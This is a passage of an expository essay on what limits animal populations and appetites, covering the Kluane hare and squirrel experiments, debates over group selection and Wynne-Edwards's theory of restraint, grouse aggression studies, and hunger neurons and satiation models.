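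The recorded cause of death can also leave out what made an animal easy to catch. Krebs and colleagues cite an experiment in which Murray and others treated wild hares for parasitic worms. Predators killed nearly all the hares in the study, but they killed significantly more of the untreated ones. Hunger could weaken hares in the same way, but the feeding experiments suggest it does not drive the crash, because predators also killed many well-fed hares.

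Predators also appear to lower births. Hares breed less from about two years before the population peak until well into the decline, and Krebs and colleagues first suspected poor food. They later found that females had the highest levels of stress hormones in summers when predators were most numerous. Stressed females had fewer young, and those young were stressed too. The team thinks this inherited stress may keep numbers low for two to five years after a crash. They have yet to show that stressed daughters go on to breed poorly, and their comparison of mothers with young covered only eight females.

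The experiment also had only one area of each fenced type, so some unknown feature of the ground might explain part of the difference. Hares moved in and out, and most of the increase on the fed areas came from hares that had moved in. The tripling therefore partly reflects where hares went to eat rather than how many more the forest could produce.

How much food matters also remains open. A mathematical model by King and Schaffer reproduced the Kluane results, and in it food shortage ends the increase while predators cause the crash. Other researchers objected that it had so many adjustable parts that it could fit almost anything. Krebs and colleagues found no sign that hares on the untreated areas lacked winter food. Over four decades, hare peaks near Kluane became lower while the shrubs that hares eat in winter increased, which is hard to square with food as the main limit. (Some of the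 shrub growth probably came from having fewer hares to browse them.)

### Ground squirrels on the same land

Arctic ground squirrels lived on the same experimental areas and ate the same chow. Karels, Byrom and colleagues followed their recovery from a decline between 1993 and the spring of 1996 in *The interactive effects of food and predators on reproduction and overwinter survival* (2000). By the end, the area with only a predator fence had twice as many squirrels as untreated land, the two areas with only added food had 3.7 and 7.3 times as many, and the area with both had 19 times as many.

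| Treatment | Hare density, relative to untreated land | Squirrel density, relative to untreated land | Female squirrels that weaned a litter | Female squirrels that survived winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 46% | 63% |
| Fence | 2 | 2 | 73% | 66% |
| Food | 3 | 3.7 and 7.3 | 77% | 63% |
| Fence and food | 11 | 19 | 83% | 64% |

The squirrels increased mainly because more females raised a litter. Winter survival was nearly the same everywhere. On untreated land, females that weaned young were about 34 grams heavier for their size when they gave birth than females that weaned none, so body condition seems to matter a good deal.

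The fence helped females wean their young, but the reason is less obvious. Birds, which could cross the fence, made 79% of the kills among collared young squirrels, and Karels and colleagues doubt that lynx and coyotes made enough of the rest to explain the difference. They think females exposed to lynx and coyotes spent less time feeding, suffered chronic stress, or both, in which case fear would limit the population even without any kills.

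This experiment has the same main weakness as the hare experiment, with only one area for each fenced treatment. But the effect was very large. The fenced and fed area reached 30 squirrels per hectare, more than four times the highest density that Karels and colleagues cite for a wild population.

### Crowding can also act through behaviour

The logistic equation would have the same form whether bounded capability or bounded motive limited the population. On the rabbit island, births fall from 0.8 to 0.5 per head as the population grows. This could be because underfed mothers lose their litters, or because well-fed females stop seeking mates once they have too many neighbours. Both would produce the same numbers in the table, so fitting models to counts cannot distinguish them. Evidence of density dependence, however strong, therefore does not refute bounded motive.

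The Kluane experiments are better evidence because they made food easier to get and the land safer, while leaving the animals' drives much as they were. The hares' density rose 11-fold. Food and protection should have made little difference if hares normally stopped at a certain density because they would not tolerate more neighbours. The squirrels' density rose 19-fold, and on the most crowded land females shared burrow systems and their litters mixed. In both species, food and predators were holding numbers at their usual level, not a dislike of crowding.

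A dislike of crowding could still limit the hare population at some higher density. Nobody found out at what density it would have stopped growing with unlimited food and no predators, because hawks and owls still hunted the hares, and those that left through the fence encountered lynx and coyotes.

The experiments are also consistent with individual animals having modest wants. With both treatments, there were 19 times as many squirrels as on untreated land, and the average female was 17% heavier in spring. Weight is only a rough guide to how much an animal eats, but these figures suggest that most of the extra food went to feeding additional squirrels, much as in the wood where each animal took only ten nuts.

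If stress is inherited in the way the Kluane team suspects, the effect of an outside limit could look like a lack of motive. In the years after a crash, hares might have plenty of food and few predators and still breed poorly. Someone who tested them only then would conclude that they didn't want more young, when they were still affected by the predators that had chased their mothers.

Hares are also a favourable case for the view that outside limits stop populations from growing, because they hold no territories and do not kill one another's young. Krebs and colleagues therefore ruled out social behaviour as a cause of the cycle. By contrast, earlier studies of ground squirrels on the open tundra found that food, burrows and the way the animals space themselves out all seemed to limit them, and that their numbers stayed steady from year to year. In many other species, animals drive rivals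 off their ground or keep them from breeding, so extra food might not change the number of breeding animals.

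## Whether animals hold back their own numbers

Ecologists speak of *self-regulation* when the members' behaviour towards one another limits a population, often below the size that its food could support. The term applies whether or not any of them is holding back. A bird that gives up breeding so that the food will last leaves no young, and neither does a bird that can't breed because a stronger one has taken the territory. The first would be a case of bounded motive, and the second is a case of bounded capability.

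### Wynne-Edwards's theory of restraint

The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards made the boldest case for restraint in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962). He argued that many animals, especially the more complex ones, have evolved ways of controlling their own population density, which usually keep their numbers below the level that would damage their food supply.

The danger he had in mind is real. On the rabbit island described earlier, a population of 500 rabbits adds 125 a year, so foxes could eat 125 a year indefinitely. If the foxes multiplied and ate the rabbits down to 100, the rabbits would add only 45 a year. A fox population that stayed small enough to leave 500 rabbits could eat almost three times as many each year.

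Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals compete for what he called conventional prizes, such as a territory or a high rank, instead of fighting over the food itself, and that the losers do not breed. This does not require animals to foresee a famine. Suppose 100 pairs of birds arrive in a wood that can feed 60 broods a year without lasting damage. If the birds divide the wood into 60 territories, 40 pairs get none, and the food lasts. This works only if those 40 pairs don't nest in the wood anyway. Wynne-Edwards thought all social behaviour had begun with this kind of competition.

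*A Possible Factor in the Evolution*, an article on clutch size in birds, notes that he also gave many examples of animals that have more young when their population is sparse and fewer as it becomes dense.

### Why laying fewer eggs may not be restraint

Animals often breed well below their physical maximum. A University of Utah lecture describes a flicker, a North American woodpecker, that laid 71 eggs in a little over ten weeks because someone kept removing eggs from the nest. A flicker stops laying much sooner when nobody removes its eggs.

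The ornithologist David Lack explained this moderation without any benefit to the group. In his view, birds lay the number of eggs that gives them the most surviving young. Suppose each extra egg in a nest lowers every chick's chance of survival by ten percentage points, because the parents have to divide the same food among more mouths:

| Eggs laid | Chance that each chick survives | Surviving young |
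|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 6 | 40% | 2.4 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |

A bird that could lay eight eggs but lays five is doing as well as it can for itself. It stops at five for the same reason that a nut gatherer stops at ten nuts, because one more isn't worth the effort.

Lack's theory can also explain why birds lay fewer eggs in crowded populations. If crowding makes food so scarce that each egg lowers every chick's chance of survival by 20 percentage points, the best clutch shrinks to two or three. The pattern that Wynne-Edwards cited fits both theories. To tell them apart, researchers would have to test whether birds that lay the usual number leave fewer surviving young over their lifetimes than they could. Counting the young from one season isn't enough, because a parent that exhausts itself on a large brood may not live to breed again.

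### How unrestrained breeders take over

The biologists George C. Williams and John Maynard Smith raised a more general problem, which Sinervo (1997) explains in *Levels of Selection*, a set of university lecture notes. If restraint had somehow evolved, an individual that ignored it would produce more young at the others' expense, and its type would spread rapidly through the group.

Imagine a population of 99 restrained females and one unrestrained female, in which daughters behave like their mothers. Each restrained female leaves one surviving daughter and each unrestrained female leaves 1.5. The unrestrained share of the population then grows as follows:

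| Generation | Unrestrained females |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 15 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The restrained females' share of the population keeps falling even when food is short. As the population grows, more young starve, but if hunger cuts the survival of both types by the same fraction, the percentages in the table stay the same. The food a restrained female leaves uneaten is available to the whole population, including her rivals' daughters. The unrestrained type keeps gaining until the collapse, even if the population is about to destroy its food supply.

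In an interview for Web of Stories, Maynard Smith recalled a talk in Oxford with Lack, Niko Tinbergen and Arthur Cain, at which all four agreed that Wynne-Edwards's ideas were interesting but basically false. They wanted to distinguish his ideas from William Hamilton's theory, now known as *kin selection*. Hamilton had shown that a gene for helping others can spread if those who benefit are relatives carrying copies of it. An animal might therefore hold back for its sisters, whereas Wynne-Edwards's theory required it to hold back for neighbours who were not close relatives.

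### When selection between groups can favour restraint

Restraint can still spread if restrained groups do much better than others, a process biologists call *group selection*. Suppose two groups each have 100 females. In one, 90 are restrained and food is plentiful, so each restrained female leaves 1.2 daughters and each unrestrained female leaves 1.8. In the other, ten are restrained and food is scarce, so they leave 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. In both groups, an unrestrained female leaves 1.5 times as many daughters as a restrained one.

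| | Restrained | Unrestrained | Restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-fed group, first generation | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Well-fed group, next generation | 108 | 18 | 86% |
| Hungry group, first generation | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Hungry group, next generation | 4 | 54 | 7% |
| Both groups, first generation | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Both groups, next generation | 112 | 72 | 61% |

The share of restrained females falls within each group but rises overall, because the well-fed group has grown and the hungry one has shrunk. This gain won't last if the groups carry on as they are, since unrestrained females will eventually take over the well-fed group too. Restraint can persist only if hungry groups die out and well-fed groups found new ones before unrestrained females take over.

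According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, group selection is most effective when groups are small, their members are closely related and rarely move between groups, and no survivors of a failed group breed elsewhere. Small groups help because some will, by chance, consist entirely of restrained animals. Migration weakens group selection because the descendants of a single unrestrained newcomer can take over a group. Most biologists think these conditions are too rare in nature for group selection to have produced much cooperation.

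Maynard Smith made the point in 1964 with an imaginary species of mouse living in haystacks. A single mated female colonises each haystack, her descendants breed there, and later the mice disperse and mix. ProSocial World's *Truth and reconciliation for group selection 9 anatomy of a model continued* objects to his assumption that even one founding gene for aggressiveness would completely replace the gene for docility before the mice left the haystack, which is the worst possible case for docility. The objection seems fair for a haystack that lasts only a few generations. At the rate in the first example, an unrestrained type that starts at 1% needs about 20 generations to take over almost completely.

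Wynne-Edwards's defenders have also argued that the critics misread him. Histories of Ecology (2012), a blog, quotes Gregory Pollock's complaint that they pictured separate groups of animals, whereas Wynne-Edwards studied continuous populations. The blog replies that Maynard Smith never accused him of assuming isolated groups, but argued that this kind of group selection would need them, because otherwise cheats would undermine the benefit to the group. If so, a continuous population makes the problem worse, since unrestrained animals can move in from neighboring areas.

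### Wade's flour beetles

In 1976 the biologist Michael Wade reported a direct test of group selection. He kept many separate populations of flour beetles and chose whole populations, rather than individual beetles, to found the next generation. In some lines he chose the largest populations and in others the smallest. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds of selection, populations in the "large" lines averaged 178 beetles and those in the "small" lines averaged 20.

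Other laboratories obtained similar results with different species and traits. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, reviewed a dozen such studies and found that every one produced a significant response, often far larger than the classical models suggest. He thinks one reason is that in those models, the selected animals mix before forming new groups. Wade kept the offspring of each population together, so differences between populations could build up over the generations. Another reason is that a population's size depends partly on how its members affect one another, and selecting whole groups can act on those interactions.

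Wade's experiments with beetles show that group selection can change the size of a population, but Wade supplied the conditions it needs. He decided which populations would found new ones and how much they would mix, and conditions in nature need not be as strict. Goodnight defends group selection, yet he lists Wynne-Edwards's account of self-regulation among its "dismal failures".

The low numbers in the "small" lines don't necessarily show restraint either. Flour beetles eat one another's eggs and young. A cannibal gets a meal and removes future competitors but shrinks its population, so a population of 20 could consist of unusually greedy beetles.

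### Self-regulation in large carnivores

Even if group selection rarely favours restraint, behaviour may still limit numbers. In *Territorial Behavior and Population Regulation in Birds*, Brown (1969) distinguished the claim that territorial behaviour limits bird populations from the claim that it evolved because it limits them. The first can be true without the second, since a bird that defends a territory for its own benefit may keep others from breeding.

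The strongest modern case for self-regulation concerns large carnivores. In *What is an apex predator?*, Wallach, Izhaki and colleagues (2015) propose that animals such as wolves and bears, which have little to fear from other predators, limit their own numbers, and that larger carnivores limit the numbers of smaller ones such as foxes. Ecologists have usually assumed that food limits the large carnivores.

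To test this, they gathered information on 121 species and ran their main analysis on the 73 with complete records. They looked at eleven traits that might slow a population's growth, including late maturity, long parental care, female territories, infanticide and the suppression of breeding by dominant females. They then combined traits that tend to occur together into a few scores. The score that explained the most variation ran from species that mature early and breed fast to species that mature late and breed slowly. Its relationship with body mass changed at an average weight of about 13 to 16 kilograms. When they used the weight of each species' heaviest individuals instead, the change came at 34 kilograms, with an uncertainty range of 18 to 63.

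Wallach and colleagues illustrate the difference with two carnivores that people brought to Australia. Red foxes are more numerous where there is more food, and they reach high densities where no dingoes control them. Dingoes, which are larger, stay at much the same density on rich and poor land if people leave their packs alone. The paper also cites a study of wolves in Yellowstone National Park, which found that aggression between wolves limited the population more than prey supply did.

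The threshold is weaker evidence than it appears because it applies to the speed of breeding, and Darwin's elephant example shows that even a slow breeder will multiply until something stops it. A second score measured reproductive suppression and infanticide, which could stop population growth. This score tended to be higher in heavier species, but neither it nor any of the eleven traits tested singly had a significant threshold.

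Wallach and colleagues compiled more direct evidence from 40 studies of bears, big cats, large canids and large otters. Eighteen supported the claim that social interactions, rather than food, limit density. That is a substantial number, but fewer than half, even in a collection assembled to document self-regulation. Wallach and colleagues warn that much of their information on the traits comes from captive animals, and that hunting has altered many of the wild populations.

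Allen, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *Can we save large carnivores without losing large carnivore science?*, mainly dispute the claim that wolves and dingoes reshape whole ecosystems, but their criticisms also matter for self-regulation. They report that all but four of the few dozen field studies on the dingo's ecological role were observational or correlational, and that these covered small areas for only a few days. Many studies of large carnivores also used unreliable counting methods, and few tested other explanations. If the counts are poor, a dingo population may look steady only because observers missed its ups and downs.

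### Restraint or coercion

Wallach and colleagues call reproductive suppression and infanticide "family planning", although in most of these cases an animal limits another's offspring rather than its own. Among the carnivore species in which some adult females do not breed, 65% practise infanticide, with dominant females killing the young of subordinates in their own group. In about half of all infanticidal carnivore species, no females are suppressed, and the killers are males that have driven out the previous breeding male.

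Animals that kill others' young need not want fewer young overall. A dominant female that kills another's pups leaves more food for her own, and may gain a helper to look after them. A male that kills his predecessor's cubs gains a chance to father his own. Because the killers benefit directly, selection on individuals can favour this behaviour even if it does nothing for the group. The mother whose young die is limited by a rival she cannot overcome, so hers is a case of bounded capability.

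Hunting provides a rough test, because it sometimes removes the dominant animals. If subordinate females in a wolf pack had no wish to breed, losing the dominant animals should make no difference to them. Wallach and colleagues report that hunting breaks up the packs, which leaves more breeding pairs and so more females with young. Poisoning and shooting dingoes to control them can even raise their numbers. This looks like a *constraint release*, an event that removes an outside limit while the animals' drives stay roughly the same. However, hunting may also leave more food for each survivor, so the loss of dominant animals may not be the only cause.

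Some cases are harder to classify. Wallach and colleagues describe a study of brown bears in which a female was less likely to have cubs if her nearest neighbour already had some. The researchers suspected competition for resources. If cubs born that year would probably die, she may be doing the best she can for herself, like the bird that lays five eggs. Her drive to breed may also be weaker while the neighbour is there, in which case the neighbour's presence has bounded her motive for the season.

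### Making grouse more aggressive

Experiments on red grouse, a ground-dwelling bird of the British moors, tested whether aggression can limit a population. Grouse numbers rise and fall in cycles. Cocks compete for territories in autumn, and young cocks must win one then to join the breeding population. One explanation of the cycles is that cocks become more aggressive some time after the population has grown dense, and so keep the next young birds out.

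Mougeot, Redpath and colleagues (2003), in *Territorial behaviour and population dynamics in red grouse Lagopus lagopus scoticus*, tested this on two moors in northern England. On each moor they chose two areas of one square kilometre. In one area they gave the adult cocks testosterone implants, which made them more aggressive for three months in autumn. In the other they used implants without the hormone, so that catching and handling the birds could not explain any difference.

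The treated cocks kept young males from settling. *The effect of aggressiveness on the population dynamics of a territorial bird* (2003) reports that the increase in aggression halved both the recruitment of young birds and the later breeding density. Populations that had been growing began to decline.

Mougeot and colleagues gave no testosterone in the second autumn, but fewer young cocks still joined the treated populations, and density remained lower through two breeding seasons. Birds from more crowded ground nearby did not make up the shortfall. The researchers infer that the cocks stayed aggressive and kept large territories for at least a year, which suggests that earlier contests affect how hard a cock fights later.

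These experiments show that aggression can lower a grouse population, but parasites, predators or food may also contribute to the cycles. The treatment was artificial, and a natural rise in aggression might be smaller or come at a different time.

### Stronger wants, fewer animals

The grouse results suggest that a species can be less numerous when its members want more. Suppose a moor has 100 hectares of suitable ground. If each cock holds two hectares, there is room for 50 cocks, and if each holds four, there is room for 25. The birds occupy the same area in both cases, but the species has half as many breeding males in the second.

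Aggression can reduce numbers even when animals are not dividing up land. Eldakar and Gallup (2011), in *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, kept water striders, insects that live on pond surfaces, in separate laboratory pools. Aggressive males can gain an advantage over other males in the same pool, but they harm the females. Over three weeks, pools with less aggressive males produced three times as many adults, while populations with highly aggressive males hardly grew.

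The animal breeder William Muir found a similar conflict in hens, as ProSocial World's *Truth and reconciliation for group selection 14 group selection in the laboratory* recounts. When he bred from the best layer in each cage, egg production fell over the generations, because the best layers had often reduced their cage-mates' laying by attacking them. Production rose 160% in six generations when he instead bred from all the hens in the most productive cages.

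Such behaviour can persist because selection favours animals that leave more young than others of their own species. A cock that doubles its territory may leave more young than its neighbours even if the moor as a whole produces fewer. The argument against Wynne-Edwards's restraint therefore also explains how taking more can spread even when it harms the species. So the density of a population is not a reliable guide to how much its animals want.

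For an individual cock, the implant experiment resembles the motive test described earlier. The treated birds shut out rivals that would otherwise have settled, so no hard barrier had kept them from defending more ground. But an untreated cock may have left the extra ground undefended because it wasn't worth another fight, or because it had all the ground it wanted.

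## How an animal's drives switch off

It is much easier to tell whether a mouse has had enough to eat than whether a grouse has all the ground it wants, because experimenters can leave food in the mouse's cage and see when it stops eating. They can also increase or reduce its hunger. Hunger is therefore one of the best-understood examples of *satiation*, the weakening of a drive once an animal has got what the drive is for. It is also a *homeostatic drive*, one that pushes a bodily variable back towards a target range and is inactive when the variable is within that range.

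### From an energy deficit to the end of a meal

A mouse burns energy all the time but eats only at intervals. Between meals it uses up the food in its gut and then starts to burn its fat. Meanwhile its hormones change. The stomach releases more ghrelin, fat cells release less leptin, and insulin falls as the supply of sugar runs down.

These hormones act on neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. AgRP neurons, which promote eating, are intermingled there with POMC neurons, which reduce it. *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states* explains that AgRP neurons have receptors for leptin and become less active when it reaches them. When a mouse goes without food, its leptin falls, these neurons become more active, and the mouse looks for food.

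*Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* summarises the traditional account, in which hunger then lasts until eating has brought the hormones back to their earlier levels. Recordings from AgRP neurons complicate this account. The neurons become active gradually during a fast, but they go quiet within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before the first bite, and stay quiet for the rest of the meal. This raises the question of how they can drive eating while they are inactive. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* proposes that they send a long-lasting chemical signal that keeps the mouse eating after they stop firing.

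Other signals help end the meal. Food stretches the stomach, and the small intestine releases hormones as food arrives, so the mouse usually stops long before its body has absorbed what it ate. Leptin works more slowly. A mouse that has lost fat tends to eat more over the following days until it has regained most of that fat.

### Changing hunger while the food stays the same

Some laboratory mice inherit two faulty copies of the gene for leptin, a hormone made by fat cells. They can't make a working version of it, so their brains respond as if the mice were starving, however fat they are. They eat far more than other mice given the same food and become obese. In 1995 several laboratories found that leptin injections made them eat less and lose weight.

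In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training*, Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson (2011) gave AgRP neurons in mice a light-sensitive protein, so that pulses of light made the neurons fire. Activating only 800 of them made the mice eat voraciously within minutes. The response was stronger when more neurons responded to the light and when the pulses were more frequent or longer. The mice needed no training, and the light made them eat but not drink. Activating POMC neurons instead reduced food intake and body weight.

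According to *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking*, activating AgRP neurons makes mice eat even when they are full, and adult mice that lose these neurons starve to death within a few days.

These experiments are motive tests, which on their own can't show whether difficulty or lack of appetite had been holding an animal back. But a laboratory mouse usually has food within reach all day, so eating more is very easy even before the experiment begins, and it stops anyway. When its AgRP neurons fire, it eats more of the same food, so it had not stopped because food was scarce or its stomach was full to capacity. This is a very clear case of bounded motive, though only for one animal and one drive.

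### A model in which food loses its value

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a mathematical account of why food stops being worth having. They build on the psychologist Clark Hull's theory, dominant in the 1940s and 1950s, that a reward is whatever reduces a bodily need. In their model the body has a setpoint for each variable it regulates, such as blood sugar, temperature or water. The drive is the distance between the body's present state and its setpoints:

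D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the present level of the first variable, h₁* is its setpoint, and n and m are numbers that control how steeply the drive rises. The reward from eating something is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

reward = D before eating − D after eating

Suppose that only energy matters, that n is 4 and m is 2, and that each bite supplies one unit of energy. The drive is then the deficit squared. An animal that starts five units short gets the following rewards:

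| Bite | Energy relative to setpoint, before and after | Drive, before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5, −4 | 25, 16 | 9 |
| 2 | −4, −3 | 16, 9 | 7 |
| 3 | −3, −2 | 9, 4 | 5 |
| 4 | −2, −1 | 4, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | −1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0, +1 | 0, 1 | −1 |

Each bite contains the same amount of food but is less rewarding than the one before, and the sixth does harm. If the bites were tiny, the reward per unit of food would be twice the deficit, so it would fall smoothly to zero as the animal approached the setpoint.

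The animal in the table behaves much like animal B, which wanted only ten nuts. It stops after three bites if each bite takes 4 units of effort. It eats five if the effort falls to 0.5 units, and still five if the food takes no effort. The lever-pressing rats showed the same pattern.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal with such a reward won't starve itself for the pleasure of eating afterwards, as long as it values later rewards less than immediate ones. The animal loses 25 units of reward if it lets its deficit grow from zero to five, and eating brings back the same 25 later, when they count for less. They show more generally that a policy that collects the most reward, discounted in this way, also keeps the body as close as possible to its setpoints.

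The model also covers animals that act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, just after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the injections lowered their temperature less and less. On the ninth day they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A homeostatic drive can therefore make an animal prepare for a future need, but that need is still limited.

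Hull's theory could not easily explain why food injected into a vein is not rewarding, even though it reduces the need for food. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates how much good a food will do from its taste and smell. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals could peck a key for water. Animals that received the water by mouth pecked eagerly, then stopped as their thirst eased, while those that received it through a tube into the stomach never took to pecking. When animals received some water each way, they stopped after the same total amount, whatever the proportions. So taste determines how rewarding a drink is, but the animal stops drinking when its body has enough water.

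A steady body weight doesn't prove that an animal has a setpoint. Some researchers think weight settles where opposing influences balance, much as rabbit numbers settle at the carrying capacity without any rabbit aiming for it. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, since any such balance can be rewritten as a drive with a setpoint. This equivalence justifies using setpoint equations, but it also means that fitting them to an animal's weight can't show that the animal wants to stay at that weight. Experiments that change hunger itself provide better evidence.

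### Satiation in the wild

Wild animals have to find their food, so they might rarely eat enough for satiation to matter. In *Predator Functional Responses*, Jeschke, Kopp and Tollrian (2002) looked at what limits a predator's consumption when prey is abundant. They count any animal that eats other organisms, including plants, as a predator, and they distinguish *handling time*, the time an animal spends catching and eating each item, from *digestion time*, the time its gut needs to process the item.

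Suppose a predator takes two hours to catch and eat its prey and ten hours to digest it. It can hunt while it digests, so digestion, the slower process, limits it to one animal every ten hours. Making prey easier to catch wouldn't raise that limit. When prey is plentiful, the predator needs to hunt and eat for only two hours in every ten.

Most of the animals with suitable data digest food more slowly than they handle it. Jeschke and colleagues list many examples, including mussels, grasshoppers, hummingbirds, moose and snowshoe hares. They found only three candidates for the opposite case, in which handling is slower. One is a sea snail that needs about 1.4 days to drill into and eat a single clam.

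An animal can still hunt while it digests, but in the model of Jeschke and colleagues, a fuller gut makes it less hungry and so less likely to search for prey. The limit on how much food its body can process therefore limits how much it seeks.

If an animal feeds only until it is full, the fraction of the day it spends feeding should equal handling time divided by digestion time. Jeschke and Tollrian (2005) tested this in *Predicting Herbivore Feeding Times*. A yellow-bellied marmot takes 0.425 minutes to chew and swallow a gram of food (dry weight) and 3.40 minutes to digest it. The ratio is 12.5%, which predicts three hours of feeding a day, and marmots in Montana fed for about three and a quarter. Across 19 species, from grasshoppers to bison, the prediction was off by an average of 27 minutes a day. Jeschke also calculated how much prey would be enough to satiate carnivores, and in data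 on five species, the amount in the field was often greater.

Jeschke and Tollrian report that mammals and birds need about twice as much energy to reach satiation when they are cold, producing milk or fattening up for migration, and that their guts are then fuller when they stop eating. So at other times they usually stop well short of what they could hold. The close match for marmots doesn't by itself show why they stop, because a marmot with an endless appetite would also feed for three hours if its gut were then completely full.

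### Whether resting means having enough

Animals that fill up quickly have a lot of time left over. In National Wildlife Federation's *Life in the Slow Lane*, the zoologist Joan Herbers recalls noticing in 1980, while gathering records of how animals spend their day, that "all kinds of creatures" spent most of their time apparently doing nothing. Jeschke and Tollrian cite figures showing that mammals on average rest or sleep for 61.5% of the day and forage for 30.5%. Lions and African wild dogs spend only about 17% of their time hunting and eating.

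*Time resources and laziness in animals* (Herbers, 1981) explains laziness with a model in which an animal works like a thermostat, starting to forage when it is hungry and stopping when it is full. If it burns one unit of energy an hour and gathers five an hour while foraging, it needs to forage for only a fifth of the time. If food becomes four times as hard to find, so that it gathers 1.25 units an hour, it has to forage for 80% of the time. The same rule therefore makes the animal look lazy where food is easy to find and desperate where it is scarce.

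But an animal may also be idle because it is hiding from a predator, avoiding the midday heat or sleeping. In *The ecology of resting behaviour in terrestrial vertebrates*, Fradin, Sih and colleagues separate such *enforced* rest from *uncommitted* rest, which an animal can give up when it needs the time for something else. Enforced rest takes up much of the day. Even elephants and large hoofed mammals, which are known for sleeping little, rest for at least 20% of it.

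An animal in uncommitted rest may still be hungry. A bird that hunts by sight gains little by searching at night, and a shorebird can't reach its feeding grounds at high tide. One species of insect-eating bat hunts around the daily peak in flying insects, which may last less than an hour, and spends much of the remaining time in its roost. These animals rest because activity would bring in too little food, which is a case of bounded capability.

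The best evidence for bounded motive is that animals keep resting when food is easy to get and activity is safe. Fradin and colleagues report that animals tend to keep resting once they have met their energy needs, even in conditions that would allow activity. Researchers have found this in wild primates, and it is common in captive animals with steady food. Captivity removes predators and most of the effort of feeding, so it resembles a test of whether animals rest only to avoid danger and effort, although a cage may also leave an animal with little else to do.

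Nobody can say how much of a wild animal's rest comes from satiation. Fradin and colleagues consider it generally difficult to measure how much of an individual's rest is uncommitted. Temperature also affects activity. Jeschke and Tollrian note that 11 of the 14 species with suitable records were less active on hotter days. Moving about always uses energy and carries some risk, so when satiation makes another meal worth almost nothing, even a little effort or risk is enough to keep an animal lying down.

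### Why selection would favour drives that stop

An appetite that never switched off would be dangerous. Suppose an animal has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being killed in each hour it feeds in the open, and it feeds for three hours a day longer than it needs to. Over a year, those extra hours would give it about a 20% chance of being killed. If it can't use the extra food, a neighbour that stops when full will leave more young.

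Appetite can rise when an animal has a use for more food. A mother producing milk can turn extra food into growing young, and a bird about to migrate can burn extra fat on the way. So selection seems to have produced drives that switch off at a point that depends on what the body can do with the food, rather than at one fixed amount. Animals that store food outside their bodies can use even more.

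Selection may also explain why animals have so much time to spare. The biologist E. O. Wilson proposed in 1975 that animals evolve to use time and energy in ways that suit the hardest periods of their lives. An animal needs a gut and a hunting technique good enough to get it through a bad winter or a demanding breeding season. It can't exchange them for ones that use less energy when conditions improve, so in easier times it fills up quickly. Jeschke and Tollrian give the example of female willow flycatchers, small American birds whose most demanding period seems to be incubation. They had an estimated 12.5 spare hours a day before nesting, five while building the nest and six while feeding their chicks.

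### Drives that check one another

An animal has many drives, and satisfying one often means neglecting another. Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that this is a main reason why organisms don't pursue a single goal to extremes. He describes drives and senses as internal substitutes for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Evolution has added many such mechanisms, and they never combine into one overall score. If a feeding animal hears a twig crack, fear can take over from hunger, and the animal runs.

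Keramati and Gutkin's equation shows how much one need could reduce the value of meeting another, although it combines the drives into one number. When an animal has an energy deficit of two units and no thirst, a bite that reduces the deficit to one is worth 3. If the animal is also three units short of water, the same bite is worth only about 0.8. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger reduced sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus.

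Competition between drives mostly affects when an animal pursues something. A thirsty animal leaves its food to drink, but once it has drunk, it wants the food as much as before. If its hunger never eased, it would go back to eating whenever nothing more urgent came up. Competing drives can keep an animal from spending its whole life on one thing, but it can reach a point of wanting nothing more only if each drive can be satisfied.

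Heylighen also writes that competition has given organisms a drive towards "maximally acquiring" resources and keeping them from others. That claim doesn't fit well with marmots that stop feeding after three hours or lions that rest for most of the day. It seems more plausible for things that help an animal outcompete its rivals, such as territory and rank, because having more than a neighbour may always be an advantage.

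### Killing and eating beyond need

Foxes in a chicken coop go on killing after they are full, so satiation doesn't always limit what animals take. The zoologist Hans Kruuk suggested in 1972 that a full stomach stops a carnivore from searching and hunting, but not from catching and killing easy prey it comes across. Jeschke and colleagues similarly assume in their model that hunger affects only whether a predator searches, and that a searching predator attacks all the prey it detects. This rarely matters in the wild, because prey scatters and a full predator doesn't go after it. In a coop, the fox can keep killing without having to search, so satiation doesn't stop it.

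Surplus killing shows that an animal that has eaten enough can still have some of the other impulses that help it get food. It also shows that a limit that works in one environment can fail in another, as when a predator gets in among chickens and kills more than it can eat.

Overeating is a more direct challenge because the animal eats the surplus. Keramati and Gutkin discuss foods rich in fat, sugar or salt, which seem to stimulate the brain's reward system even when the body needs no more energy. They represent this by adding a bonus, T, to the reward for each bite. With a bonus of 4, the sixth bite in the table is worth 3 instead of −1, the seventh is worth 1, and the eighth −1. The animal therefore stops after seven bites, two units above its setpoint. In their simulations, animals given very tasty food also settled at a higher level than those given ordinary food.

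Keramati and Gutkin added the bonus to describe overeating, so it doesn't explain why animals overeat. In their model, a very tasty food raises the limit without removing it, which seems roughly right for real animals too. An obese mouse may eat considerably more than a lean one, but not a hundred times as much. Its appetite and its gut would both have to change a great deal before it could eat as much as a whole population.

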